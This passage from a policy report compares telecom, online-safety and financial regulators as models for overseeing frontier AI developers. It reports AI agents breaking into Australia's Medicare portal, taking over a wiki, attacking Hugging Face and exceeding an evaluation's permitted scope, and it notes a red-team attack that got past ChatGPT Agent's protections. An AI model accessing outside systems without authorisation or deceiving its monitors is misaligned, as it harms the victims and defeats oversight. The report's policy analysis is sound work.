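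The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom watch a company's systems and algorithms at work through a remote connection, or have the company run a test while officials look on, normally after at least seven days' notice. Ofcom can also enter premises and carry out an audit. It can order a skilled person's report, in which an outside expert investigates a suspected failure at the company's expense. Ofcom either appoints the expert or approves the company's choice, so it has more control over who investigates than the under secretary has over who assesses a developer under the FRONTIER Act.

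An information notice can also require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the reply. If the company ignores the notice, knowingly gives false information or destroys evidence, prosecutors can charge the named manager as well as the company. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A manager who took all reasonable steps to prevent the offence has a defence. This gives the manager a personal reason to read the reply before the company sends it.

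An AI regulator could copy these powers almost unchanged. It could ask a developer to report every case in the past six months in which one of the developer's AI agents entered an outside computer system without permission, then send an expert to check how thoroughly the company had searched. But officials have to suspect a problem before they can ask about it, so information notices are a poor way to learn of a new kind of danger.

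### Reports of network outages

Phone companies must report large network outages to the FCC whether or not it already suspects a problem. Under rules that the FCC extended to most types of network in 2004, a company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and affects enough people. The threshold is usually 900,000 user-minutes, which is the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes. An outage would reach it by cutting off 30,000 people for half an hour, or 7,500 people for two hours. Outages that affect 911 emergency calls have separate reporting criteria.

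A traditional phone or mobile company must send the FCC a short notification within two hours of discovering a reportable outage. It must then send a fuller report within three days and a final one explaining the cause within 30 days. These staged deadlines let a company raise the alarm before it understands what went wrong. The FCC presumes the reports are confidential because a list of a network's weak points would help an attacker.

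A phone company can work out whether it has to report an outage without judging how serious it was, which leaves little room for dispute. Outages are also fairly easy to discover, because customers complain when their phones stop working. Even so, companies can be slow to grasp the scale of a failure. In April 2014, a counter in call-routing software in Colorado reached its preset limit, and parts of seven states lost 911 service for up to six hours. More than 6,600 emergency calls failed. The system had raised alarms but ranked them as minor.

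### The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021

An outage report helps a regulator after something has failed. Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 is a closer precedent for frontier AI because Parliament passed it to prevent rare and very damaging attacks, including those by foreign governments. A 2019 government review had found that operators had too little commercial reason to invest in security. Customers rarely choose a phone network for its defences, and an operator bears only part of the damage if an attack disrupts the whole country.

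The Act added a general security duty to the Communications Act 2003. Operators must identify and reduce the risks of a "security compromise", prepare for one, and limit and repair the damage if one occurs. A compromise can be a loss of service or data as well as unauthorised access, so the duty applies to both accidents and attacks.

Ministers then set out more specific measures in regulations. For instance, operators must monitor access to the most sensitive parts of their networks and keep the records for at least 13 months. A code of practice from December 2022 adds technical detail and sets the earliest deadlines for the largest operators, those with relevant turnover of £1 billion or more. The code is not binding, but Ofcom can make an operator explain why it did not follow the code, and Ofcom and the courts take the code into account when deciding whether an operator has met its duties.

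Ofcom supervises all this. It can order an operator to run tests, including ones that use a real attacker's techniques, and it can interview staff and inspect equipment. The operator pays. Ofcom also runs a voluntary scheme called TBEST, in which specialists use intelligence about current threats to attack an operator's live systems and see how far they get.

Operators must tell Ofcom "as soon as reasonably practicable" about any security compromise that has a significant effect. When there is a significant risk of a compromise, they must also warn users who might be affected. Ofcom can share the information with other companies, the public and overseas regulators, and must alert ministers to the most serious cases.

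The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives Ofcom and ministers technical advice about threats. Its analysis underlies much of the code, but it has no power to punish an operator.

Ministers keep the most political decisions for themselves. They can designate a supplier as risky and direct operators to limit or stop using its equipment, if national security requires it and the step is proportionate. In October 2022 they designated the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and directed 35 operators to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

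The Huawei case also shows the limits of expert testing. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, which Huawei funded and British officials oversaw, examined the company's products for security flaws. By 2019 its oversight board had reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and no material progress on the problems it had raised a year earlier. The testers did their job well, but they could not make Huawei fix its software, and ministers did not yet have statutory power to issue vendor directions.

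### AISI as the technical adviser

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could take the NCSC's role alongside an AI regulator. The regulator would enforce a security duty and demand information, AISI would test models and advise on the results, and ministers would decide national security questions about particular models. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports a similar plan in Australia, where a new regulator would enforce the law and the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments.

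A good reason to keep the testers separate is that developers are likely to be franker with researchers who cannot fine them. That frankness has already been useful. In 2025 CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI's partnership with the two bodies also let AISI test its safeguards against biological misuse.

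Outside evaluators have also passed information to developers. On 3 August 2026 AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity evaluation, which AISI had started nine days earlier. In October METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review that found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

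All this access depended on a company's consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen if AISI and the company disagree about safety. OpenAI quickly fixed the two flaws CAISI found, but they were ordinary software bugs that cost little to fix. Advice to delay a major product would test its cooperation more.

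For the regulator and AISI to work together as Ofcom and the NCSC do, the regulator would need the power to order a developer to give AISI access if the developer refused. Parliament would also have to decide what AISI tells the regulator. Developers would be more guarded with AISI's researchers if AISI reported everything it saw, but if it reported nothing, the regulator could remain unaware of a danger AISI had already found. A statute could require AISI to report evidence of a severe danger and otherwise let it keep what developers share confidential.

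The telecoms model transfers best to the parts of AI safety that resemble ordinary computer security. The NCSC knows how to protect a sensitive system, restrict access to it and log what users do, and a developer can apply the same methods to model weights and internal agents. Nobody has comparable experience of preventing a capable model from deceiving the people who monitor it. A code on this would rest on much weaker evidence, and AISI would have to revise it often.

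The telecoms code's timetable would not suit frontier AI. Some of its deadlines run to March 2028, more than six years after the Act became law, because operators have to replace equipment in thousands of buildings. A frontier developer might release a dozen models in that time, and it can add logging and access controls much faster than BT can replace its masts.

The directions on Huawei suggest another use for the Act's approach in Britain, where most of the important developers are foreign. Ministers gave their orders to British operators, so they never had to make Huawei do anything. Under the same approach, they could direct banks or power companies to stop using a model that AISI considered dangerous, whether or not its developer cooperated. That would protect British systems that relied on the model, but it would not protect against attackers abroad who used it.

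### Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act and California law

The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives would require any frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers these events:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model;
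- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The developer would have to report the incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The report would give the date, explain why the incident was critical and state whether it involved internal use. The developer could amend the report later, so it would not need to finish its investigation before filing.

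If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would also have to report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. That agency might therefore learn about a dangerous model two days before the officials who could issue an emergency order against it. The developer could easily send the urgent report to both.

The quarterly summaries that large developers would file on internal use could alert officials to a risk before it caused an incident. But the summaries would contain the developer's own assessment, so they would omit any problem the developer had overlooked.

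California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report most incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Its definitions are also narrower: theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that lost control of a model without anyone being hurt would not have to report it under that heading, even though a catastrophe regulator needs such warnings.

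### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files.

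OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

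The email reporting the breach went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The public heard about it later in September, when the government announced it (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

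OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell the victim, Services Australia. Laws on cyber incidents usually expect the organisation under attack to report the incident, but Services Australia did not know about the breach. For most of that time OpenAI did not know either, although it had the records that would have revealed it.

Suppose that each of the following rules had applied to OpenAI and that it discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest date consistent with the documents.

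| Reporting rule | Deadline | Would it have caught the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, critical safety incident | 15 August | Only if the hack counts as loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act, imminent danger to life | 13 August | No, as nobody's life was at risk |
| FRONTIER Act, quarterly summary of internal use | 30 September, if summaries follow calendar quarters | Perhaps, but after Australia already knew |
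| California's SB 53 | 27 August | Almost certainly not, as nobody was hurt |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 17 August | Only if the breach counts as serious |
| Australia's planned law | "Rapidly"; no number of hours yet | Probably, as a cybersecurity incident |
| An FCC-style rule for any unauthorised entry to an outside system | Two hours after discovery on 12 August | Yes |

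SB 53 was the only American rule in the table in force at the time, and it probably did not require OpenAI to report anything. The EU code, which OpenAI signed in 2025, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. A report under the code would have gone to officials in Brussels.

The result under the FRONTIER Act depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill's definitions do not cover. The government could argue that OpenAI had plainly lost control of an agent that was hacking a foreign government's website. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agent was still doing its assigned research, though by means nobody had authorised, and that nothing suggested it had resisted an attempt to stop it. The other categories would not apply, because the breach exposed no model weights, caused nothing close to catastrophic harm and involved no known deception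 of OpenAI.

The breach happened while the model was still in training, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The bill's reporting duty usefully includes unreleased models, but it might not cover a model that misbehaves before its training passes the bill's computing threshold. Congress could avoid this problem by covering any model that a developer intends to train past the threshold.

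If the breach did qualify, a report on 15 August would have reached Washington 26 days before OpenAI emailed Australia. The report might not have gone any further, because the bill's reporting section does not make the developer warn the victim, and it requires the under secretary to restrict reports to staff who need to see them. Britain's telecoms law is better here because operators must warn users at risk and Ofcom can inform regulators abroad. An AI law should require the developer to tell the organisation its model has broken into, through a contact monitored at night and on weekends.

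The most useful change would be to replace "loss of control" with events that a company can recognise without a legal argument, such as a model entering an outside system without authorisation or disabling a monitoring tool. The FCC does something similar by measuring outages in user-minutes. This list would produce some trivial reports, perhaps many from a company that runs billions of tests. The regulator could ask for immediate notice when a model breaches somebody else's system and accept a monthly list of lesser events.

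Even a two-hour reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. Earlier discovery would require a duty on developers to look for incidents, similar to the monitoring that British telecoms operators must do. The regulator could set a maximum time for reviewing the logs of any agent with internet access and use an information notice to check that the developer met it. After OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, an Ofcom-style regulator could also have demanded a list of similar cases. OpenAI's search had found the Medicare breach by 12 August, so officials might have learned of it about a month sooner if the demand had also covered cases found later.

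Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that in September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents besides the breach and began a new process for reporting safety problems internally. A month later, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, wrote that OpenAI rated two newly disclosed cases "critical" but had discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. By then the company had acknowledged, in a statement quoted by CTech, that the industry lacked "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

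Australia has not settled on a standard either. Its ministers have announced penalties for companies that do not report quickly, but the official recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only to "consider" mandatory reports with a deadline. These reports would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, so they could include a model that deceived its developer without hacking anyone.

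### Whistleblowers

A reporting rule does little if a company knows about an incident and keeps it quiet. Earlier in 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them not to talk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Either way, the public learned of the incident from journalists and unnamed staff.

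SB 53 would have given some of those employees limited help. It forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against staff who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. But it protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who came across the wiki takeover while doing other work would not qualify under that provision. The takeover may also not have been dangerous enough to count. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which is of limited use when the people at fault are senior managers.

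The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the under secretary, so an employee could do so too. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could ignore those from the public. An office with few staff would be tempted to ignore them, and might miss a report that contradicted a company's account. Congress could require officials to read any report from someone who works, or has worked, for a frontier developer.

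British law already protects workers who tell an approved body about a danger to health and safety or a breach of a legal duty, and it overrides any confidentiality agreement that would prevent this. Ofcom is on the list of approved bodies, and ministers could add a new AI regulator. The US Securities and Exchange Commission goes further and can pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million. Protection from dismissal is a weak incentive for an AI researcher whose shares in the company may be worth millions, but an award of that size might outweigh any loss on the shares.

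## Who writes the safety rules, and how fast

The FCC used its general rulemaking power to set the two-hour deadline for reporting a phone outage, and it can change the deadline without going back to Congress. Frontier AI laws will leave a lot to rules of this kind, because a statute can require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities but cannot list every test. Whoever writes these rules largely decides how strict the law is, and has to finish before the models they cover are obsolete.

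### Notice and comment at the FCC

The FCC makes most of its rules through notice and comment, a procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets for federal agencies. It publishes a proposal and explains its legal basis. Anyone can send comments, usually over a month or two, and then reply to other people's. Staff draft a final order that answers the significant objections, and the commissioners vote on it. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Opponents have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to strike it down on the grounds that the FCC exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or gave poor reasons.

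The FCC proposed its 2015 net-neutrality rules in May 2014, received nearly four million comments, and voted the following February. The rules took effect in June 2015, 13 months after they were proposed. Internet providers did not know whether the rules would survive until a court upheld them a year later.

An agency can skip the comment stage if it has "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly. Congress could give an AI regulator a clearer power by copying the one it gave the workplace safety regulator in 1970. That agency can issue an emergency standard with immediate effect if workers face grave danger, and then has six months to complete the ordinary procedure. But in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its emergency standard on Covid vaccination at large employers because the standard went beyond workplace safety.

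The ordinary procedure is slow partly because outsiders can find mistakes and officials must give reasons. The White House's unpublished August framework for releasing new models went through none of these steps.

### Codes of practice at Ofcom

In the Online Safety Act, Parliament set broad duties and told Ofcom to write codes describing how companies could meet them. Ofcom consults on a draft and sends it to a minister, who can direct changes on limited grounds such as national security. The minister then puts it before Parliament, and either House has 40 days to reject it. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code, which takes effect 21 days later.

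A company that adopts the measures in a code counts as having met the duty, an arrangement called a safe harbour. It can use other measures instead, but must keep a record of how they satisfy the Act. This gives a small firm without a legal department a list to follow, while letting a large firm try measures that might work better.

The Act became law on 26 October 2023, and Ofcom began consulting on illegal content two weeks later. It published the final codes in December 2024, and the duties became enforceable on 17 March 2025, almost 17 months after the Act passed. By the end of June Ofcom was consulting on further measures, including some for livestreams.

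A safe harbour is riskier when the code deals with catastrophes. Suppose a code specifies a written test for biological weapons risk. A developer's model gets a reassuring score, but its staff find that the model can coach a novice through the laboratory work. Under a strict safe harbour, the developer has complied even though it knows about the danger. Britain's telecoms security code avoids this problem because Ofcom and the courts only take it into account. An AI statute could do the same, or could withdraw the safe harbour from a company that knows of a danger the code doesn't cover.

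The EU has already written a code of practice for frontier models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with about 1,000 participants. The code appeared in July 2025, more than nine months after work began and two months late. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign and has to show compliance another way.

### Platform commissions with expert councils

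Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net-neutrality rules. In a 2020 paper for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, he, Philip Verveer and Gene Kimmelman proposed a different kind of agency, a Digital Platform Agency, to oversee the largest online companies. It would enforce two old common-law principles, a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm and a duty to deal fairly with other businesses. A code council of industry and public representatives would turn those duties into codes of conduct, which the agency could approve and enforce.

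Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado proposed a similar design in a 2022 bill, which he reintroduced in 2023 with Senator Peter Welch of Vermont. Five commissioners would run a Federal Digital Platform Commission with powers to investigate, make rules and impose fines. An 18-member council would give the commission draft codes and technical standards. Six members would come from the platforms, six from public-interest groups and universities, and six would be technical experts. The 2023 version also covered companies whose content is generated mainly by algorithms, which would include chatbot providers.

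The council is the part most worth copying for frontier AI. Specialists would draft the rules, public officials would decide on them, and the platforms could not outvote everyone else. The process might still be slow, because the commission would have to seek public comment on the council's proposals. Some of the work would also have to stay secret, because a published test of whether a model helps with pathogens could guide an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass it. The council could publish the standard a model must meet but withhold the test questions.

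Wheeler does not think an existing regulator could do the job. In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (2024), a podcast by Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, he said that current agencies lack the necessary culture, structure and personnel, and suggested that a more agile approach would probably need a new agency. In March 2026, he and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, called for an expert federal agency to set expectations for AI companies. Their Brookings article, *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), treats the concentration of decisions in a few companies as a more immediate risk than machines escaping human control. In September, Wheeler argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that AI labs' decisions need to serve the public interest.

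Wheeler's own 2020 plan gave companies a part in drafting the rules, so his objection is to their having the final say. But his agency would have a broader purpose than preventing catastrophes, and the two purposes can conflict. He and Baer want other businesses to have fair and non-discriminatory access to frontier models, while a catastrophe regulator may need a developer to keep a dangerous model away from nearly everybody. If one commission had both duties, its statute would have to specify which came first.

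### Industry rules under a government supervisor

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) gives industry a larger role. At FINRA, the SRO for American brokers, staff draft a rule with advice from committees of brokers, and the board approves it. FINRA then files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or start a longer review, and the whole process can last no more than 240 days from publication. If the SEC misses its deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. Approved rules bind nearly every broker in the country, because federal law requires them to join FINRA.

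Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation on this pattern. It would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design them at first, but the body would later write its own tests and keep them private. It would also use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier, which could include a capable model trained with little computing power.

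The Treasury-backed plan would let Wall Street and Silicon Valley set safety standards together, partly because financial firms are worried about AI-assisted hacking, Claims Journal reported. That might produce good rules on cybersecurity, but banks have less reason to care about a model that deceives its developer.

#### If the industry body stops writing rules

Thomas warns that an SRO's easiest course under this arrangement is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. His remedy combines the powers of two existing supervisors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard on a particular subject, but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can add to or delete an SRO's rules. His proposed AI supervisor could request a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO failed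 to respond adequately.

The electricity industry, whose SRO Google cites as a model for AI, shows why the second power matters. In February 2011 cold weather shut down power plants across Texas. Investigators from FERC and the SRO, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, recommended better winter protection, and the SRO issued voluntary guidance. Ten years later a winter storm shut down plants again. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and Texas attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The first mandatory cold-weather standard for power plants took effect in April 2023, 12 years after the 2011 shutdowns.

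A supervisor also has to be willing to use its power, and FERC never compelled action in those ten years. Thomas would limit the AI supervisor further so that a president could not use it to take over the SRO. The supervisor could intervene only on listed subjects, after public comment and with reasons that a court could review. These precautions are sensible, but they would bring back much of the notice-and-comment procedure, so the SRO would make rules quickly only when its members wanted them.

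Whether an AI SRO would be constitutional is less certain. Courts do not let Congress give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control. In November 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a horse-racing SRO because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the SRO's rules. Congress gave the commission that power the next month. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a private company that helps the FCC run its phone and internet subsidies, because the FCC keeps the final decision. A supervisor that can rewrite an AI SRO's rules therefore makes the SRO easier to defend in court as well as harder to stall.

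An SRO can also adopt a strict rule and leave it unused. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that deserved it. SLCG works for the lawyers who bring and defend securities lawsuits, so it is not a neutral judge, but it is still surprising that FINRA restricted no firms at all.

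Nguyen and colleagues would reduce the conflict of interest by splitting the funding. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. This would stop companies from funding the people who set their requirements, but it would need a donor or government willing to pay.

The leading developers disagree about how much of this to leave to industry. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency that can block a release from the day the agency opens, as the aviation regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers a US-led international forum. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understands the pragmatic case for starting with Hassabis's voluntary scheme but told Fortune that it needs "a clear and precise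 roadmap" to a mandatory one.

### An accounting-style standards board

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that neither the industry nor the president should draft the safety rules. He thinks any federal AI regulator would end up taking orders from the White House, and that developers already have many of the internal processes they need. Microsoft, for instance, has put more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI through an internal review since 2019. In his view, developers still lack a written standard that someone independent can check them against.

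Gadinis takes the solution from accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it ran like a club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. An AI board with a similar reputation could help reassure foreign governments, which Nguyen and colleagues expect to be wary of an American body that industry funds.

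Accounting boards can be very slow, however. Work on the international standard for insurance contracts began in 1997. The board published the final version in 2017, and it took effect in 2023. Boards have also moved quickly for the wrong reasons. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, the international board skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify assets to avoid reporting some losses. The American board loosened its own rules in April 2009, three weeks after members of Congress berated its chairman at a hearing.

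Companies follow accounting standards because securities laws and stock exchanges require it. An AI board would need similar backing from a statute and an agency to enforce it, so Gadinis's plan would not remove the White House from the system altogether. But the plan would make it harder for a president to rewrite a test halfway through a review.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

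The rules that American developers have actually agreed to came from a meeting at the White House. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document that the administration calls both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

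- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The first layer starts before release, which is useful. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the document creates no legal duties and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. President Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a start.

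Other laws give the commitment a little force. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and securities law forbids companies to mislead investors. A developer that announced all four layers and had built only two could be breaking these laws, but one that openly abandoned the commitment, or appointed a friendly auditor with a narrow brief, probably would not be. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

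The voluntary AI commitments that the Biden White House collected from 16 companies, starting in July 2023, give some idea of what to expect. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies' public disclosures against those commitments, and the average score was 53%. For securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have done security work without publicising it, but the public had no way to tell.

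The signers of the new commitment also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They would be drafting rules as an SRO does, but without a supervisor. Competitors who agree to hold back products can break antitrust law, so the signers may avoid discussing the most important subjects. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with an antitrust exemption, and that the government could then buy AI only from companies that follow the resulting standards.

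### How far models advance while officials write a rule

METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizons of AI models double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days, or about 5.9 months, for its rules on licensing assessors. At the rate METR reported, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(5.9/3.6), or roughly three, in that period.

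| Process | Length in months | Growth in time horizon at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| One quarterly update of Hassabis's tests | 3 | 1.8-fold |
| A 180-day rulemaking | 5.9 | 3-fold |
| Drafting the EU code of practice | 9.3 | 6-fold |
| The 2015 net-neutrality rules, from proposal to effect | 13 | 12-fold |
| The Online Safety Act, from passage to first enforceable duties | 17 | 26-fold |
| The SAFE AI Act's delay before most measures apply | 18 | 32-fold |

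If the best model could do ten-hour tasks when officials started writing a rule, its successors could do 31-hour tasks by the end of a 180-day rulemaking. After 17 months, they could do tasks of about 260 hours, more than six weeks of full-time work. A rule based on what the first model could do would probably miss the main dangers of later models.

The calculation shows how out of date a regulator's picture of the technology could become, but it does not measure danger. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a model that can handle tasks 26 times as long is not necessarily 26 times as likely to help with a biological weapon. It also still fails about half of the tasks of that length. The doubling rate could change in either direction, and a small change matters over long periods. If the horizon doubled every six months instead, the increase over 17 months would be about 7-fold rather than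 26-fold.

Some rules also stay useful for much longer than others. A duty to report stolen weights within 72 hours would be just as useful after 17 months, but a rule that named a particular benchmark might be worthless by then. The Online Safety Act also did not have to take so long, because Parliament chose to delay the duties on illegal content until Ofcom had finished its codes. An AI statute could bring a general safety duty into force at once and let the detailed codes follow.

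### Principles and detailed rules

A general duty of that kind is a principle, such as "protect model weights against theft by well-funded criminals". A detailed rule might be "two employees must approve any copying of the weights". Jonas Schuett and colleagues compared the two approaches in their 2024 paper *From Principles to Rules*. Detailed rules make it clear what companies must do and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer and suit a regulator that does not yet know which precautions work best, but they leave companies less certain about what is required and cost more to enforce, because officials have to judge each case.

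The paper recommends that regulators start with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, urgently build their own expertise, and make the requirements more detailed as knowledge improves. This advice is based on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions still hold for preventing a model from deceiving its monitors. They are less convincing for logging, access controls and incident deadlines, where other industries have decades of experience and a regulator could write detailed rules immediately.

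Principles do little without the close supervision that Schuett and colleagues recommend alongside them. A developer told only to be "safe" will interpret the word in its own favour, and a regulator with a dozen staff will struggle to prove the developer wrong.

Another difficulty is that American law requires a regulator to give fair notice of what it prohibits before it punishes anyone. When enforcing its ban on indecent broadcasts, the FCC had for years tolerated isolated swear words on live television. In 2004 it took a stricter view and applied it to programmes that Fox had already broadcast. The Supreme Court threw out the findings against Fox in 2012 because the FCC had not given fair notice. An AI regulator that fined a developer for breaching a vague principle could lose in the same way. It would be in a stronger legal position if it used the principle to order developers to fix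 dangers, and fined them only for disobeying an order or breaking a published rule.

### Competition between private regulators

Dean Ball proposes a more radical answer to the speed problem in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that the government should license private bodies to write standards and certify developers. Unlike brokers under FINRA, developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could hire specialists at market salaries, revise a standard in weeks, and compete to find better methods.

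Ball is right about the hiring and probably about the speed, but private regulators might compete on leniency, as the credit rating agencies did. The government could revoke a lax regulator's licence, which would make its certificates worthless and give developers some reason to avoid it. Officials would have to notice the laxity first, though, and Ball's case for private regulators assumes that the government lacks expertise.

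*Both Eyes Open*, a 2023 paper by Paolo Bova and colleagues, models this kind of market mathematically, assuming that companies and private regulators copy whichever strategies earn the most. In the model, rewarding regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire. A vigilant regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody, earns nothing and stops investing in better tests. *Both Eyes Open* recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. These results come from a model rather than a real market, but they suggest that a legislature could easily choose the wrong incentives.

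The protection from lawsuits is harder to justify. It would matter most when a certified model contributed to a disaster that the private standard had failed to anticipate, and these are the risks that developers most need a reason to look for beyond the standard. If a customer used such a model to release a pathogen, the victims could still sue the customer, who probably couldn't pay them.

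## Fines and orders to stop

Lawsuits after a disaster come too late to protect the victims, so a regulator needs penalties that make breaking a safety rule unprofitable and the power to stop a model that is about to do serious harm. The FCC can announce large fines, but it depends on the Justice Department to collect them.

### How the FCC fines a company

The FCC begins with a notice of apparent liability, which sets out the rules it thinks a company has broken, the facts and a proposed fine. The company replies in writing. If the reply does not persuade the FCC, the agency issues a forfeiture order that sets the fine.

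The company can then pay and ask a federal appeals court to review the order, or it can do nothing. The FCC cannot seize the money. It can refer the case to the Justice Department, which has five years from the order to sue but does not have to. If it sues, the trial starts from scratch, and the jury does not have to defer to the FCC's findings.

AT&T and Verizon challenged this system after the FCC fined them about $57 million and $47 million, respectively, in 2024 for mishandling customers' location data. The companies had sold the data through intermediaries to services such as roadside assistance until 2019, and journalists reported in 2018 that outsiders were abusing it. Both companies paid the fines, then argued that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury trial first. They relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court had barred the Securities and Exchange Commission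 from imposing fraud penalties through its own hearings.

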